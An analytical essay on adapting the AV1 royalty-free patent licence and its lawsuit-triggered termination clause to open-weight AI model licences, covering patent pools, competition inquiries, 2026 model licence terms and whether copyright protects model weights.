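# Adapting the AV1 patent licence to open-weight AI models with use restrictions

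## Patent licences, open-weight models and use restrictions

AV1 is a video compression format. The companies behind it license their patents on it to everyone free of charge under the Alliance for Open Media Patent License 1.0. Anyone who accepts these terms and then sues over patents in AV1 loses the licence. AI developers have begun to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes under licences that forbid harassment, malware or other misuse. A developer can do little about a breach once the model is on someone else's computer, so a rule that ends the licence automatically looks attractive. Whether such a rule could work for AI models depends first on the kind of right being licensed.

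### What a patent, a copyright and a contract do

A patent lets its holder stop anyone else from making, using, selling or importing an invention for about twenty years, but only in the countries that granted the patent. Someone who arrives at the same idea independently, without knowing of the patent, still infringes it.

A copyright covers a particular work, such as a novel or the code of a program, and arises without an application. The holder can stop others from copying, adapting or distributing that work, but cannot stop someone from writing a different program that does the same job. A patent or copyright holder can sue infringers they have never dealt with.

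A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but it can restrict them far more than a patent or copyright could, since they can agree to almost any lawful restriction. Suppose a developer offers a file on terms that ban surveillance. Ana accepts the terms and gives a copy to Ben, who has agreed to nothing. The developer can enforce the ban against Ana under the contract, but generally needs a patent or copyright to enforce it against Ben.

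A licence is permission from the owner of such a right, usually on terms. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that when a licensee breaks the terms, the owner may have claims for both breach of contract and infringement of the underlying right. Either way, the owner has to be ready to go to court or arbitration.

### AV1 and the case for a free patent licence

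Two devices can exchange video only if both follow the same format, which means carrying out the calculations in its specification. A patent on one of those calculations therefore applies to every maker of a compatible phone, browser or television, including those who wrote all their own code and so would not infringe copyright.

By the mid-2010s, licence fees for the leading video formats had become a grievance. Stout's *The Alliance for Open Media*, an analysis from a consulting firm, cites an estimate by the network-equipment maker Cisco that a licence for H.265 could cost up to 16 times as much per unit as one for its predecessor, H.264. Cisco had an interest in the dispute and the figure is an upper limit, so it is better evidence of the industry's mood than of what a typical manufacturer paid. In September 2015 Cisco joined Amazon, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix in founding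 the Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia) to build a format that nobody would have to pay to use. Some of the founders had already been working on their own formats. In the founding announcement, *Alliance for Open Media Established to Deliver Next-Generation Open Media Formats*, Cisco's Jonathan Rosenberg spoke of joining forces with the designers of Daala, Thor and VPx.

The Alliance published AV1 in 2018. Its members include some of the world's largest patent holders, according to AOMedia's *Welcome to the Alliance for Open Media*. This matters because the value of a free patent licence depends on the patents it covers.

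The complaints were about uncertainty as well as price. A manufacturer that does not know who will demand money, or how much, may avoid a format altogether. When a third party announced a joint programme in 2019 to license patents on AV1 for a fee, AOMedia replied that it had been founded to escape that environment and that its licence set the patent terms in advance. Members and non-members receive free patent rights, and in exchange they make the same commitment with their own patents. AOMedia took this policy from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The announcement also showed its limit, since a patent owner who has neither joined the Alliance nor taken the licence has made no such commitment.

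### Weights that a developer cannot take back

A stored AI model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, describes them as the settings that a model learns during training and that shape how it responds. Current open-weight models have from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights, according to Gillin (2026) in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*. Developers can publish the weights without publishing the training data or code, which is one reason many lawyers and programmers refuse to call these models open source.

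Most people use AI as a hosted service, in which the developer runs the model on its own machines and customers send it requests. The developer can then see who is sending requests and can stop answering them. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules may lose access. A developer can also cut off all its customers at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in the world because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

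A developer cannot cut off access to weights it has already published, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware and needs no connection to the company that trained it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get round its built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). According to the licensing proposal by Contractor and colleagues, an owner who runs an app store or a cloud service can cut off a licensee who breaks the terms, but an owner without that technical control can only threaten legal action.

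The largest models complicate this a little, because few people can run them at home. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fill 1.56 terabytes. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026, *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*) found seven companies already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Those companies can close a customer's account. Moonshot AI can't do so itself, although it could put pressure on them.

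The only control a developer can apply without anyone else's cooperation is to restrict the release of the weights. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a risk framework under which it may restrict the open release of future models' weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

### Where use restrictions came from

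Lists of forbidden uses came into AI licensing from research ethics. Contractor, McDuff and their co-authors, several of them members of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, first circulated their proposal for licences with behavioural terms in 2020. By then companies and governments had issued many statements of ethical principle about AI. The researchers cited a survey of 84 such statements and objected that no outside body enforced them. Developers could also withhold a model, as OpenAI had done in 2019 when it first published only a much smaller version of its text generator GPT-2. A licence with behavioural terms looked like a middle course, in which the developer shares the model and keeps a legal claim against people who abuse it.

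Contractor and colleagues drafted two kinds of sample clause. The first turns ethical principles into promises, such as not using the technology to spread lies or propaganda. The second addresses a model's known weaknesses. One such clause would bar licensees from using a sound classifier to identify people for legal or security purposes, where this could affect their livelihood or liberty, if it had not been tested across different kinds of voice. Another would limit a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States to use in that region. Clauses of the second kind are much easier to judge because people can agree on facts such as location.

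They also saw the trouble with vague terms. The licence of JSON, a common data format, requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", and they remark that most users can convince themselves that they comply. Their hope for compliance rested largely on corporate lawyers, who read licences before a company adopts a tool and would rather avoid a lawsuit. They offered no data for this guess, which is plausible for large firms but has little to do with a lone harasser.

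According to the proposal, control over use matters most for models that are expensive to recreate, such as GPT-3, which reportedly cost over $10 million to train. A competitor with enough money can train its own model and owe the first developer nothing, whereas nobody can build a compatible AV1 player that avoids the patents on AV1's essential steps, however much they spend.

Actual licences followed in 2022. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under a RAIL licence in July, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out the next month under a close relative. Both licences listed forbidden uses and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same list on the next recipient. Large companies then wrote their own licences, of which Meta's for its Llama models is the best known. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, an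 overview from June 2026, Meta's licence sets limits on use and geography, ends free commercial use above a certain number of users, and bans training competing models with Llama. DeepSeek's early releases also came with use restrictions, but its later ones do not.

### The licences on leading models in 2026

Open-weight models are no longer a niche. Gillin, citing Vercel's figures, reports that their share of traffic through the company's gateway, which routes requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter that August were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. Both counts cover developers who route requests through an intermediary, so they exclude private copies of models and everyone who uses ChatGPT directly.

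Licence terms for open-weight models vary, sometimes within one company's range. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little more than keeping copyright notices in place, and forbids no use. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese comparison of licences from late August, and the licence text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* show how far some flagship models have moved from permissive terms.

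| Model and developer | Terms beyond notices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Forbidden uses, a ceiling on users, no training of competing models | TechTarget |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Separate agreement for companies that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months; large products must display the name | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Separate agreement for sellers of model access or AI work assistants with group revenue above $50 million in 12 months | Huxiu |
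| MiniMax M3 (MiniMax) | Authorisation for products with annual revenue above $20 million; smaller ones show a label and send a notice | Huxiu |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | No rights at all for companies with monthly revenue above $20 million | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | None: Apache 2.0 | Huxiu |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | None: MIT | Huxiu |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | None: MIT | Huxiu |

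Most of the new restrictions concern money. Hosting open models for other people has become a business, and the companies that trained the models want a share of it. The K3 licence's only rule about conduct is that the licensee must obey the law. Some licences besides Llama's still list forbidden uses. A non-commercial licence that MiniMax issued in 2026, reproduced in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, has an appendix that bars users from producing illegal content, supporting any military purpose or exploiting minors. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 also excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Huxiu attributes the US exclusion to lawsuits by Hollywood studios. The stated reason for the other three is unsettled regulation, and MiniMax says compliance is harder with open weights than with a hosted service because other people deploy and modify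 the model independently.

A developer that adds restrictions risks losing users. In April 2026, MiniMax required written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model. Two months later it eased the terms for M3, and some users who had complained thanked it. Huxiu argues that a restriction becomes a disadvantage when an MIT-licensed model of similar quality is available. Even so, permissive terms are not universal. In a May 2026 survey of 68 models, cited by TechTarget, the analyst firm RedMonk found 40 that were not closed. Half of these counted as open weights and half as "weights available", a category whose licences may restrict use.

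### Ending a licence for misuse

Some model licences already work partly like AV1's. OpenMDW, a permissive AI model licence from the Linux Foundation that Nvidia adopted in 2026, ends a recipient's rights if the recipient joins a lawsuit claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that some people may find including copyright excessive, because programmers who object to the use of their code as training data would lose their rights to the model if they sued. Under Devstral 2's licence, a company's rights depend instead on its monthly revenue.

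Could a model licence end when a licensee misuses the model, as the AV1 licence ends when a licensee sues? The two cases differ in two ways. First, lawsuits and revenue figures leave records, while misuse may go unnoticed. The *Alliance for Open Media Patent License 1.0* ends a licensee's permission on the date it starts the suit, and nobody at AOMedia has to notice or decide anything. If someone uses a model to harass a former partner, the developer may never find out, and if it does, the two sides may disagree about whether the messages amounted to harassment. Second, losing a licence hurts only someone who needs one. A company that loses the AV1 licence can be sued for infringing the patents, but lawyers dispute whether any comparable right covers a file of weights.

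## How the AV1 licence works and how it has held up

The AV1 patent licence is fewer than a thousand words long, with four clauses and twelve definitions. The definitions set out most of how it works. Nobody signs or negotiates it, because AOMedia publishes the same text for everyone.

### The clauses

In clause 1.1, every patent holder granting the licence (a "Licensor") allows every user of it (a "Licensee") to make, use, sell, offer for sale, import or distribute AV1 encoders, which compress video, and decoders, which turn it back into pictures. The permission is free, worldwide and perpetual, and the holder can revoke it only where the licence allows. It also binds anyone who later acquires the patents, so a holder cannot sell a patent to a company that has promised nothing and let the buyer sue.

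Under clause 1.2.1, anyone who makes, sells, offers for sale, imports or distributes an AV1 encoder or decoder must offer their own necessary patents under the same licence. They must also include the licence text, in the root directory if they distribute source code and in the documentation or legal notices if they distribute anything else. Clause 1.1 also permits use, but clause 1.2.1 attaches no conditions to it, so a person who only watches an AV1 film has neither obligation. This omission hardly matters in a patent licence, because few viewers own video patents. It would matter a good deal in a licence for AI models, because a harasser who runs a downloaded model at home is only using it.

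Under clause 1.2.2, each patent holder grants permission directly to the licensee. A television maker that buys a decoder chip gets its patent rights from each patent holder separately, not from the chip maker, which cannot grant sublicences. If the chip maker later loses its own licence, the television maker keeps its rights.

Clause 1.3, on defensive termination, is the part that the drafter of an AI licence would most like to borrow. A licensee loses its permission if it sues anyone, claiming that an AV1 encoder or decoder infringes necessary patent claims, or if it keeps such a suit going or voluntarily joins one. It also loses its permission if an agent or affiliate sues. An affiliate is a company under common control, usually through more than half of the votes, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the clause by having a subsidiary sue. The clause exempts a company that is answering an AV1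 suit brought against it, and anyone who sues to enforce the licence. It does not provide for a warning, time to put things right, or revival of the licence if the company drops the suit.

The clause is better read as covering only suits over AV1. It describes suits "asserting that any Implementation infringes Necessary Claims", and the exemption for answering a suit also concerns suits "regarding an Implementation". The wording could be tidier, though, because "initiates patent litigation" comes well before any mention of AV1, and someone could read it as covering every patent suit.

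Under the disclaimer in clause 1.4, the specification and the Alliance's own software come "as is", and the patent holders expressly decline to promise that AV1 infringes nobody's rights. A company that adopts AV1 therefore carries the risk that an outsider owns a patent on it.

### How a distributor becomes a licensor

A Licensee is anyone who exercises the patent rights that the licence grants. The Licensors are the participants in the Alliance working group that developed AV1, plus any Licensee that makes, sells, offers for sale, imports or distributes an AV1 encoder or decoder. For example, a small company that ships a browser that plays AV1 video is a Licensee because playing AV1 relies on other companies' patents. It is also a Licensor because it distributes the browser, so it licenses its own necessary patents to every other Licensee, even if it has never read the licence.

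The licence covers only the Licensor's "Necessary Claims". A patent ends with a list of numbered claims, each of which defines something that others may not do without permission. A claim is necessary if the Licensor owns or controls it, now or in the future, and it passes either of two tests. It passes the first, which comes from the W3C, if nobody could follow the specification without infringing it, and the second if the Alliance's official software infringes it.

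The software test covers more patent claims than the W3C test. Suppose engineers know two ways of calculating a result the specification requires, and a company has patented the one the Alliance's software uses. The claim doesn't meet the W3C test, because anyone can use the other way. It is still a Necessary Claim under the software test, so companies can ship the official software without rewriting it to avoid patents of this kind.

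Under its definition of Encoder, the licence covers an encoder only to the extent that it produces video an AV1 decoder can read. If a chip compresses video into both AV1 and H.265, the licence covers only the AV1 work. Components count only as parts of an AV1 encoder or decoder. An engineer can check these limits by looking at the output. They don't depend on what the video shows or why someone made it, so the licence applies equally to compressing police surveillance footage and wedding videos.

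### One lawsuit among three companies

Suppose Arden ships AV1 decoders in its phones, Bexley in its televisions and Corby in its web browser. Each company owns a few patents that AV1 needs, and none has joined the Alliance. By shipping AV1, each has become both a licensee and a licensor, so each may use the AV1 patents of the other two and of every Alliance participant for free.

Arden then sues Bexley, claiming that Bexley's televisions infringe one of Arden's AV1 patents. Bexley has a good defence, since Arden gave it a licence to that patent by distributing AV1. Arden also loses its own licences as of the day it files. It loses the licence from Bexley, and also those from Corby and all the Alliance's participants, even though it has sued none of these others. If Arden keeps selling phones with AV1 in them, it infringes the patents of all these companies.

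Bexley can sue back over its own AV1 patents without losing its licences, because it is responding to a suit. Arden has not sued Corby, so if Corby sued Arden over AV1, it could not rely on that exception and would have to argue that it was enforcing the licence. The exemption for enforcement expressly includes intervening in a case that someone else has started, but it is less clear whether it covers a separate infringement suit by Corby. Arden's main reason not to sue is the prospect of facing every AV1 patent holder at once, and the licence is not entirely clear about how freely those it has not sued could act.

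People who bought Arden's phones keep their permission to use AV1, because it comes directly from the patent holders. The licences Arden has granted also continue, because they are perpetual and clause 1.3 ends only the licences of the party that sues. Arden would not have lost any licences if it had sued Bexley over a battery patent or a television's H.265 decoder.

Arden also keeps its copyright licence to the Alliance's code, so it could go on copying and editing the code, although running it would infringe patents. According to Alliance for Open Media's *License*, the Alliance releases its software under the patent licence together with the BSD 3-Clause Clear License, a permissive copyright licence. Clause 1.3 ends only "patent licenses granted under this License", and the BSD text has no such clause. If an AI developer copied this arrangement but owned no patents on its model, a misuser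 would lose a worthless patent licence and keep the copyright licence to the weights.

All of this assumes that Arden wants to keep selling phones. A company that owns patents but sells no products doesn't need an AV1 licence, so the risk of losing one wouldn't deter it from suing.

### What the W3C policy allows and forbids

AOMedia modelled its patent policy on that of the W3C (2004). Companies that join a W3C working group promise to license, free of charge, the patents needed to implement the group's standard. Belonging to the W3C does not by itself create this duty. A participant can exclude a particular patent by naming it within 150 days of the first public draft, and one who leaves the group within 90 days of that draft has no duty to license. Participants in AOMedia's working groups agree to follow the same licensing requirements, as if AV1 were a W3C standard.

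The AV1 licence is stricter than the policy in several places. *Universal Royalty-Free Reciprocity* (Eltzroth and Dini, 2026) has the fullest comparison. Dini founded Sisvel, which sells licences to AV1 patents, and Eltzroth is legal director of the DVB Project, a standards body whose members may charge for patents. Their conclusions about free licensing suit companies that charge for licences, but anyone can check their reading of the clauses against the licence and the policy.

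A single paragraph of the W3C policy can be read as allowing three levels of reciprocity. A patent holder may require a licensee to license its own patents back to the holder. The holder may also require the licensee to offer those patents to everyone, and may let the licensee make the same demand of everyone who accepts that offer. Each level is optional for the patent holder under the W3C policy, but the AV1 licence makes all three compulsory. The W3C policy also provides that an implementer who makes clear that it does not accept the licence has not accepted it. The AV1 licence has no equivalent provision.

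| | W3C policy | AV1 licence from AOMedia |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing back | Patent holder may require it | Compulsory for every distributor |
| Refusal by an implementer | Recognised | Not mentioned |
| Claims covered | Those nobody can avoid when following the standard | The same, plus any that the official software infringes |
| Which suits count | A suit against the patent holder over any W3C standard | A suit against anyone over AV1 |
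| What the suing company loses | The sued holder may suspend its own licence | All holders' licences end |

The AV1 licence's lawsuit clause is narrower than the W3C policy's in one respect, since only lawsuits over AV1 trigger it, and much harsher in the others. One could question whether ending the suing party's licences from every patent holder is compatible with the W3C policy, which mentions only suspension by the holder who has been sued and bars further conditions. The Alliance says its licence is meant to fulfil the W3C commitments.

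The bar on further conditions is the most awkward part of the W3C policy for anyone adapting the AV1 licence. A royalty-free licence under the policy may not restrict how people use any technology or impose "other restrictions on behavior of the licensee". The policy allows customary terms about running the licence, such as which country's law applies, but not a clause against harassment or malware.

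The ban applies to patent holders who have promised to license on W3C terms. These include the Alliance's working-group participants, who could not add a rule against harassment to their AV1 patent licences without breaking that promise. The ban does not legally prevent an AI developer that has made no such promise from adding use restrictions. But the developer would be reversing a deliberate choice in the original licence, so it could not fairly describe the result as the AV1 licence with one clause added.

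The policy gives no specific reason for the ban, but its stated goal is the widest adoption of web standards, which rules of conduct would probably hinder. Many companies may hold patents on one standard. If each could add its own rules, a browser maker would have to follow all of them, and a patent holder could write rules that hurt its competitors. The problem is smaller for a model released by one developer, because it starts with a single set of rules. It would return if everyone who modified the model became a licensor, as AV1's distributors do, and could add rules.

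The W3C's one exception for conduct covers patent suits. A company that sues over a standard is trying to charge for patents that others expect to use freely, so it seems fair for those others to withdraw their own patents in return. Someone who uses a model to write malware takes nothing back from its developer, and the people harmed are usually not parties to the licence. A drafter can answer that, in exchange for the licence, the user promises not to misuse the model instead of contributing patents. That seems reasonable, but the reason for ending the licence is then to protect third parties, and nothing in the AV1 licence or the W3C policy was written for that purpose.

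### Patent holders who stayed out

A company that owns a patent on AV1 can charge what it likes for it if the company neither takes part in the Alliance's working group nor distributes AV1. Many such owners have joined a patent pool, in which an administrator sells one licence to the patents of several companies.

Sisvel runs one of the AV1 patent pools. The patent owners listed in its *AV1 Licensing Program* include Dolby, the Korean research institute ETRI, JVCKenwood and IP Bridge. Sisvel replied to the Alliance in *AOM’s AV1 patents aren’t free* (2020), writing that users are "just not paying directly for them". That describes reciprocity fairly, although it fits a large patent owner much better than a small manufacturer with no patents to license in return.

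The other pool belongs to Access Advance and is for companies that process and transmit video over the internet, including streaming, social media and messaging services. These companies mostly use encoders on their own servers. According to *Video Distribution Patent Pool*, one licence covers AV1, its predecessor VP9, H.265 and the newer format VVC. For device makers, Eltzroth and Dini compare AV1's advertised price of zero with Access Advance's published VVC rates of $0.277 to $1.677 per device.

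Google had met the same problem with VP8, an earlier format that it also offered for free. MPEG LA, a patent pool administrator, began to assemble a pool of VP8 patents. As a single wealthy sponsor, Google was able to solve the problem in 2013 by taking a licence from MPEG LA that let it extend the rights to other companies using the format.

Some companies appear to be bound by the AV1 licence but deny it. In October 2022 Qualcomm stated that it "has not accepted the unilateral terms asserted by AOM" and reserved all its rights (Qualcomm 2022). Eltzroth and Dini point out that Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips implement AV1, which would seem to make Qualcomm a licensor. Dolby has declared that it "has never accepted, and does not intend to be bound by" the licence, and it offers its AV1 patents through pools or individual paid agreements.

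It is uncertain whether a company can ship AV1 and still refuse the licence. The definition of Licensee covers whoever exercises rights "granted under this License". Qualcomm could argue that it exercises no such rights, and that at worst it infringes other companies' patents. If so, it keeps its own patents and risks a lawsuit from Alliance members. Under the Alliance's text, shipping the product is enough to accept the licence, and Qualcomm's patents are already free to everyone. Eltzroth and Dini write that there is little case law on the licensing policies of royalty-free standards bodies. They add that the main defence of such standards, a 2022 paper, cited no decisions on the W3C policy and relied instead on cases about open-source software. The automatic exchange of patents at the centre of the AV1 design therefore has little direct support from the courts, and the drafter of an AI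 licence should not treat it as settled law.

### Competition authorities and the case for reciprocity

In July 2022 the European Commission opened a preliminary inquiry into the Alliance. Slides by the law professor Contreras (2024) reproduce its concern that compulsory free cross-licensing might stop innovators from offering AV1 technology on other terms and remove their incentive to innovate. According to TVBEurope's *European Union closes investigation into Alliance for Open Media licensing policy*, the inquiry centred on the termination clause. The two descriptions are consistent, because the threat of losing the licence makes it hard for a licensee to charge for its patents.

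The Commission closed the inquiry on 23 May 2023 for "priority reasons" and stated that it had found neither compliance nor a breach. De Coninck, whose team of economists advised the Alliance during the inquiry, stresses in *European Commission closes antitrust investigation of royalty-free licensing policy for SEPs* that the Commission took no further action. The closure is therefore little evidence either way about whether the licence is lawful.

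On the same day the Alliance published a set of clarifications. Under the most important one, participants and licensees are free "to also offer, negotiate, and accept different FRAND terms", and companies that do not want the AV1 licence may ask for such terms. FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms are the usual standard for patents on technical formats and generally allow a royalty. The Alliance insisted that this changed nothing in its policy or its licence, but Eltzroth and Dini see a step away from compulsory free licensing. Dolby cited the clarification when it repeated its refusal.

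The clarification probably changes little for most companies, since few would pay for a patent they can use for free. The exception is a company with valuable patents of its own, which might rather pay royalties than license those patents to everyone. It can now ask to do so. A licence that forbids certain uses can hardly offer the same option, because selling exemptions from a ban on malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the ban.

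American officials have also become interested. In September 2025 Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, spoke about private consortia that require free cross-licensing. She said such arrangements can help competition, but argued that members who are dominant users of the technology can "fix the price of royalties at zero" and then push the standard until outsiders must license their inventions for nothing. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research, she said. The passage that Eltzroth and Dini quote does not name the Alliance, although the description fits. Dini's IPWatchdog article, *The DOJ Understands Royalty-Free Licensing is Far from Free* (2025), treats the speech as a sign of closer attention to come, but Eltzroth and Dini concede that enforcement may not follow.

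Critics also object that the bargain is uneven. A manufacturer without patents pays nothing and licenses nothing in return, while a company with a large portfolio licenses it to that manufacturer and everyone else. Eltzroth and Dini call this discriminatory. They add that companies that depend on royalties will avoid a body with such rules, which deprives the standard of their engineers' contributions. This second objection seems stronger, because the Alliance has no way to bring in companies that would lose more in royalties than they would gain from AV1.

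The defence comes from *Preserving the Royalty-Free Standards Ecosystem*, a 2022 paper by Contreras, Bekkers and colleagues. Eltzroth and Dini believe it was written for the Commission's inquiry. Contreras, Bekkers and colleagues observe that royalty-free standards, which include Bluetooth, USB, HTML and HTTP, see comparatively little litigation, which spares everyone the cost. They count "universal reciprocity" among the mechanisms that let these standards succeed in the market. The examples are impressive but do not prove that reciprocity is the cause. Technology companies may choose free licensing mainly for standards with few valuable patents, and companies have earned royalties on video compression for decades.

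The Open Source Initiative's *Why open video is vital for Open Source* welcomed the end of the European inquiry and added that reciprocal patent terms are common in software, citing the Apache License. Even while its inquiry was open, the European Commission proposed a regulation on standard-essential patents in April 2023 that would have exempted royalty-free standards. It withdrew the proposal in February 2026. How competition law treats AI developers who share licence terms is a separate question.

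### Dolby, Snap and Meta

The dispute reached the courts in March 2026, when Dolby sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in the United States and Brazil. Access Advance (2026), whose pool includes Dolby's patents, called this the first AV1 patent claim against a streaming platform. According to TechSpot's *Dolby sues Snap over video compression patent claims*, Dolby alleges that Snapchat uses its inventions in both H.265 and AV1. Dolby argues that the Alliance does not control all the patents in AV1, and that other companies had filed many of the basic video coding patents before the Alliance finished the specification. It wants damages, an injunction (a court order to stop) and a ruling that it has no duty to license these patents on FRAND terms.

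The last request shows a legal risk of using a royalty-free standard. In an ordinary standards body, a patent owner that takes part usually promises FRAND terms, which limit what it can charge and make an injunction hard to get. A company that stays out of a royalty-free body has made no such promise. Eltzroth and Dini call this a paradox because users of a supposedly free format may face greater legal risk than users of one that charges. Streaming Learning Center's *When There's No FRAND* (2026) adds that Dolby accuses Snap of wilful infringement, for which an American court can triple the damages. Dolby bases this on an earlier H.265 pool licence, which it says shows that Snap knew about the patents.

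Dolby's US case against Snap began with four patents. According to the patent litigation news site ip fray (2026), Dolby sought an AV1 injunction over one of them, which covers a method of packing video data compactly. In Brazil, Dolby filed separate cases over H.265 and AV1, and in April the judge in the AV1 case gave Snap five days to justify its use of the patents. *Dolby doubles down on Snap* (ip fray, 2026) reports that on 8 June Dolby added five patents to the US case and filed a third Brazilian complaint, over H.265. Around the same time, Dolby repeated that neither it nor Access Advance owes anyone FRAND terms for AV1, according to *Dolby ratchets up the pressure on Snap* (Ritti, 2026). In July Snap turned to the English courts over the H.265 side of the dispute (ip fray, *Snap seeks UK court intervention in Dolby-Access Advance HEVC licensing dispute*, 2026).

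Clause 1.3 did not deter Dolby. Its licensing arm, which brought the cases, collects royalties, and Dolby denies ever having taken the AV1 licence. The clause covers affiliates, so if another Dolby company distributed AV1 products, the group could in theory lose its rights to the Alliance members' patents. That loss would matter only if someone then sued Dolby. Eltzroth and Dini accept that some patent owners in the pools are arguably bound by the licence because they implement AV1, and that these owners have repudiated it. A company that Dolby sues might try to prove that Dolby is bound, since the company would then have a free licence to the patents in the case. It would first have to persuade a court that a company can accept the licence while declaring that it refuses.

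Meta, a board-level member of the Alliance, took a licence from Access Advance's streaming pool at the end of June 2026, according to Scherer's *Meta takes VDP license, testing Big Tech's AV1 'royalty-free' model* (2026). Industry experts told Scherer that the decision could reshape the debate over whether AV1 is truly free. Telecompaper's *Meta takes up licence for Access Advance VDP patent pool* reports that Meta also licensed the separate H.265 and VVC pools, and that Alibaba joined the streaming pool on 1 July. Meta's paid licences cover several formats, including AV1, so nobody outside the deal can tell how much of the price, if any, was for AV1 patents. Meta may mainly have wanted the other formats.

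In April 2026, a lawyer for companies that use AV1 gave a narrower defence of the "royalty-free" label, telling Ritti (2026) that the format is clearly royalty-free as far as patent holders who join the Alliance are concerned. The Alliance seems to use the label less now. Eltzroth and Dini counted 14 uses of "royalty-free" in the 2018 press release for AV1 and one in the September 2025 announcement of its successor, AV2.

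In August 2026 Access Advance (2026) looked beyond streaming services and invited patent owners to help it explore a pool covering AV1 and AV2 in devices and software. If the pool goes ahead, another company will be asking phone and television manufacturers for royalties on the format that the Alliance created to spare them such fees.

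## Choosing the legal right behind a weights licence

Ending a licence restores only the legal restrictions that the licence had lifted. The *Open Weights Permissive License*, catalogued in ScanCode LicenseDB, allows users to do everything with the weights that "would otherwise infringe" the licensor's rights, including copyright, patents and trade secrets. If nothing a user does would infringe those rights without the licence, losing that permission does not change what the user may legally do.

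In the earlier example, Ana accepted a developer's terms, and Ben got the file from her without accepting any. Suppose Ana's licence ends if she harasses someone with the model, and she does so but keeps the file and continues to use it. The developer now needs a legal claim over what Ana does next, and ideally over what Ben does too. That claim could rest on copyright, contract, trade secret law or the European Union's database right. Patents on how the model works are another possibility, but they raise separate problems.

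### Copyright in a file of numbers

Copyright would serve the developer best. If it covered the weights, Ana would infringe after termination by copying the file, by publishing it or a fine-tuned version, and arguably by running it, since running it copies the weights into a computer's memory. Ben would need a licence too. According to Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, a law firm's note on an open-source case, a court order to stop is easier to get with a copyright claim than with a contract claim, and the winner may also recover legal fees and statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of loss.

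*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) makes the fullest argument that American law gives developers no such right. It begins with authorship. The US Copyright Office announced in 2023 that it would register a work containing AI-generated material only for the parts a human created. The Office compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client who tells an artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how.

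Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. Developers choose the data and the method, but nobody chooses the individual weights. An algorithm starts with billions of random numbers and adjusts them until the model's predictions improve. They conclude that weights are probably unprotectable in most cases.

Another objection to copyright in weights is that they are functional. The US Copyright Act excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, whatever form they take, and weights amount to a procedure for turning an input into an output. Courts have repeatedly refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

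A developer could answer that the defendants in those software cases usually copied one element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves, whereas Ana copies the whole file. In a case that Apple brought, an appeals court established in 1983 that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, is infringement even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand, and weights have no such original. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on free speech, likens weights to object code because both instruct a machine and not a person. That likeness counts against free speech protection for weights, but in copyright it would help the developer.

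Developers might also try to protect the weights indirectly, for example through copyright in the training data. American copyright can protect a collection if someone selected or arranged its contents with a little creativity, which the Supreme Court found missing from a telephone directory in 1991. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this is creative enough. Even if it were, the developer would have to show that the model is substantially similar to the collection, and it rarely would be.

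Another idea is to make the model memorise text the developer wrote, and then argue that anyone who copies the model copies the text. Henderson and Lemley find this technically dubious. They also doubt that any company would try it, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument about their own books and articles.

Courts have since split on that question. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a tracker of AI lawsuits, the court took the song lyrics that the models produced in response to prompts as proof that the models contained them. The High Court in London had just held, in a case between the picture agency Getty Images and Stability AI, that a model is not an infringing copy. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI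 and copyright* treats the two rulings as directly opposed. They may be compatible, though, because according to the tracker's summary the London court had no evidence that the model stored any pictures. Getty's case was on appeal in February 2026.

American law does not settle the matter either. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the statute's definitions, normally a good guide, do not settle whether weights are a copy of a work. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that weights are stable files and therefore meet the requirement that a copy be fixed in a lasting form. This would remove one possible objection to copyright in weights, because the law protects only fixed works, but it would not show that weights meet the authorship requirement. A finding that a model contains song lyrics gives rights to the songwriters, not the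 company that trained it.

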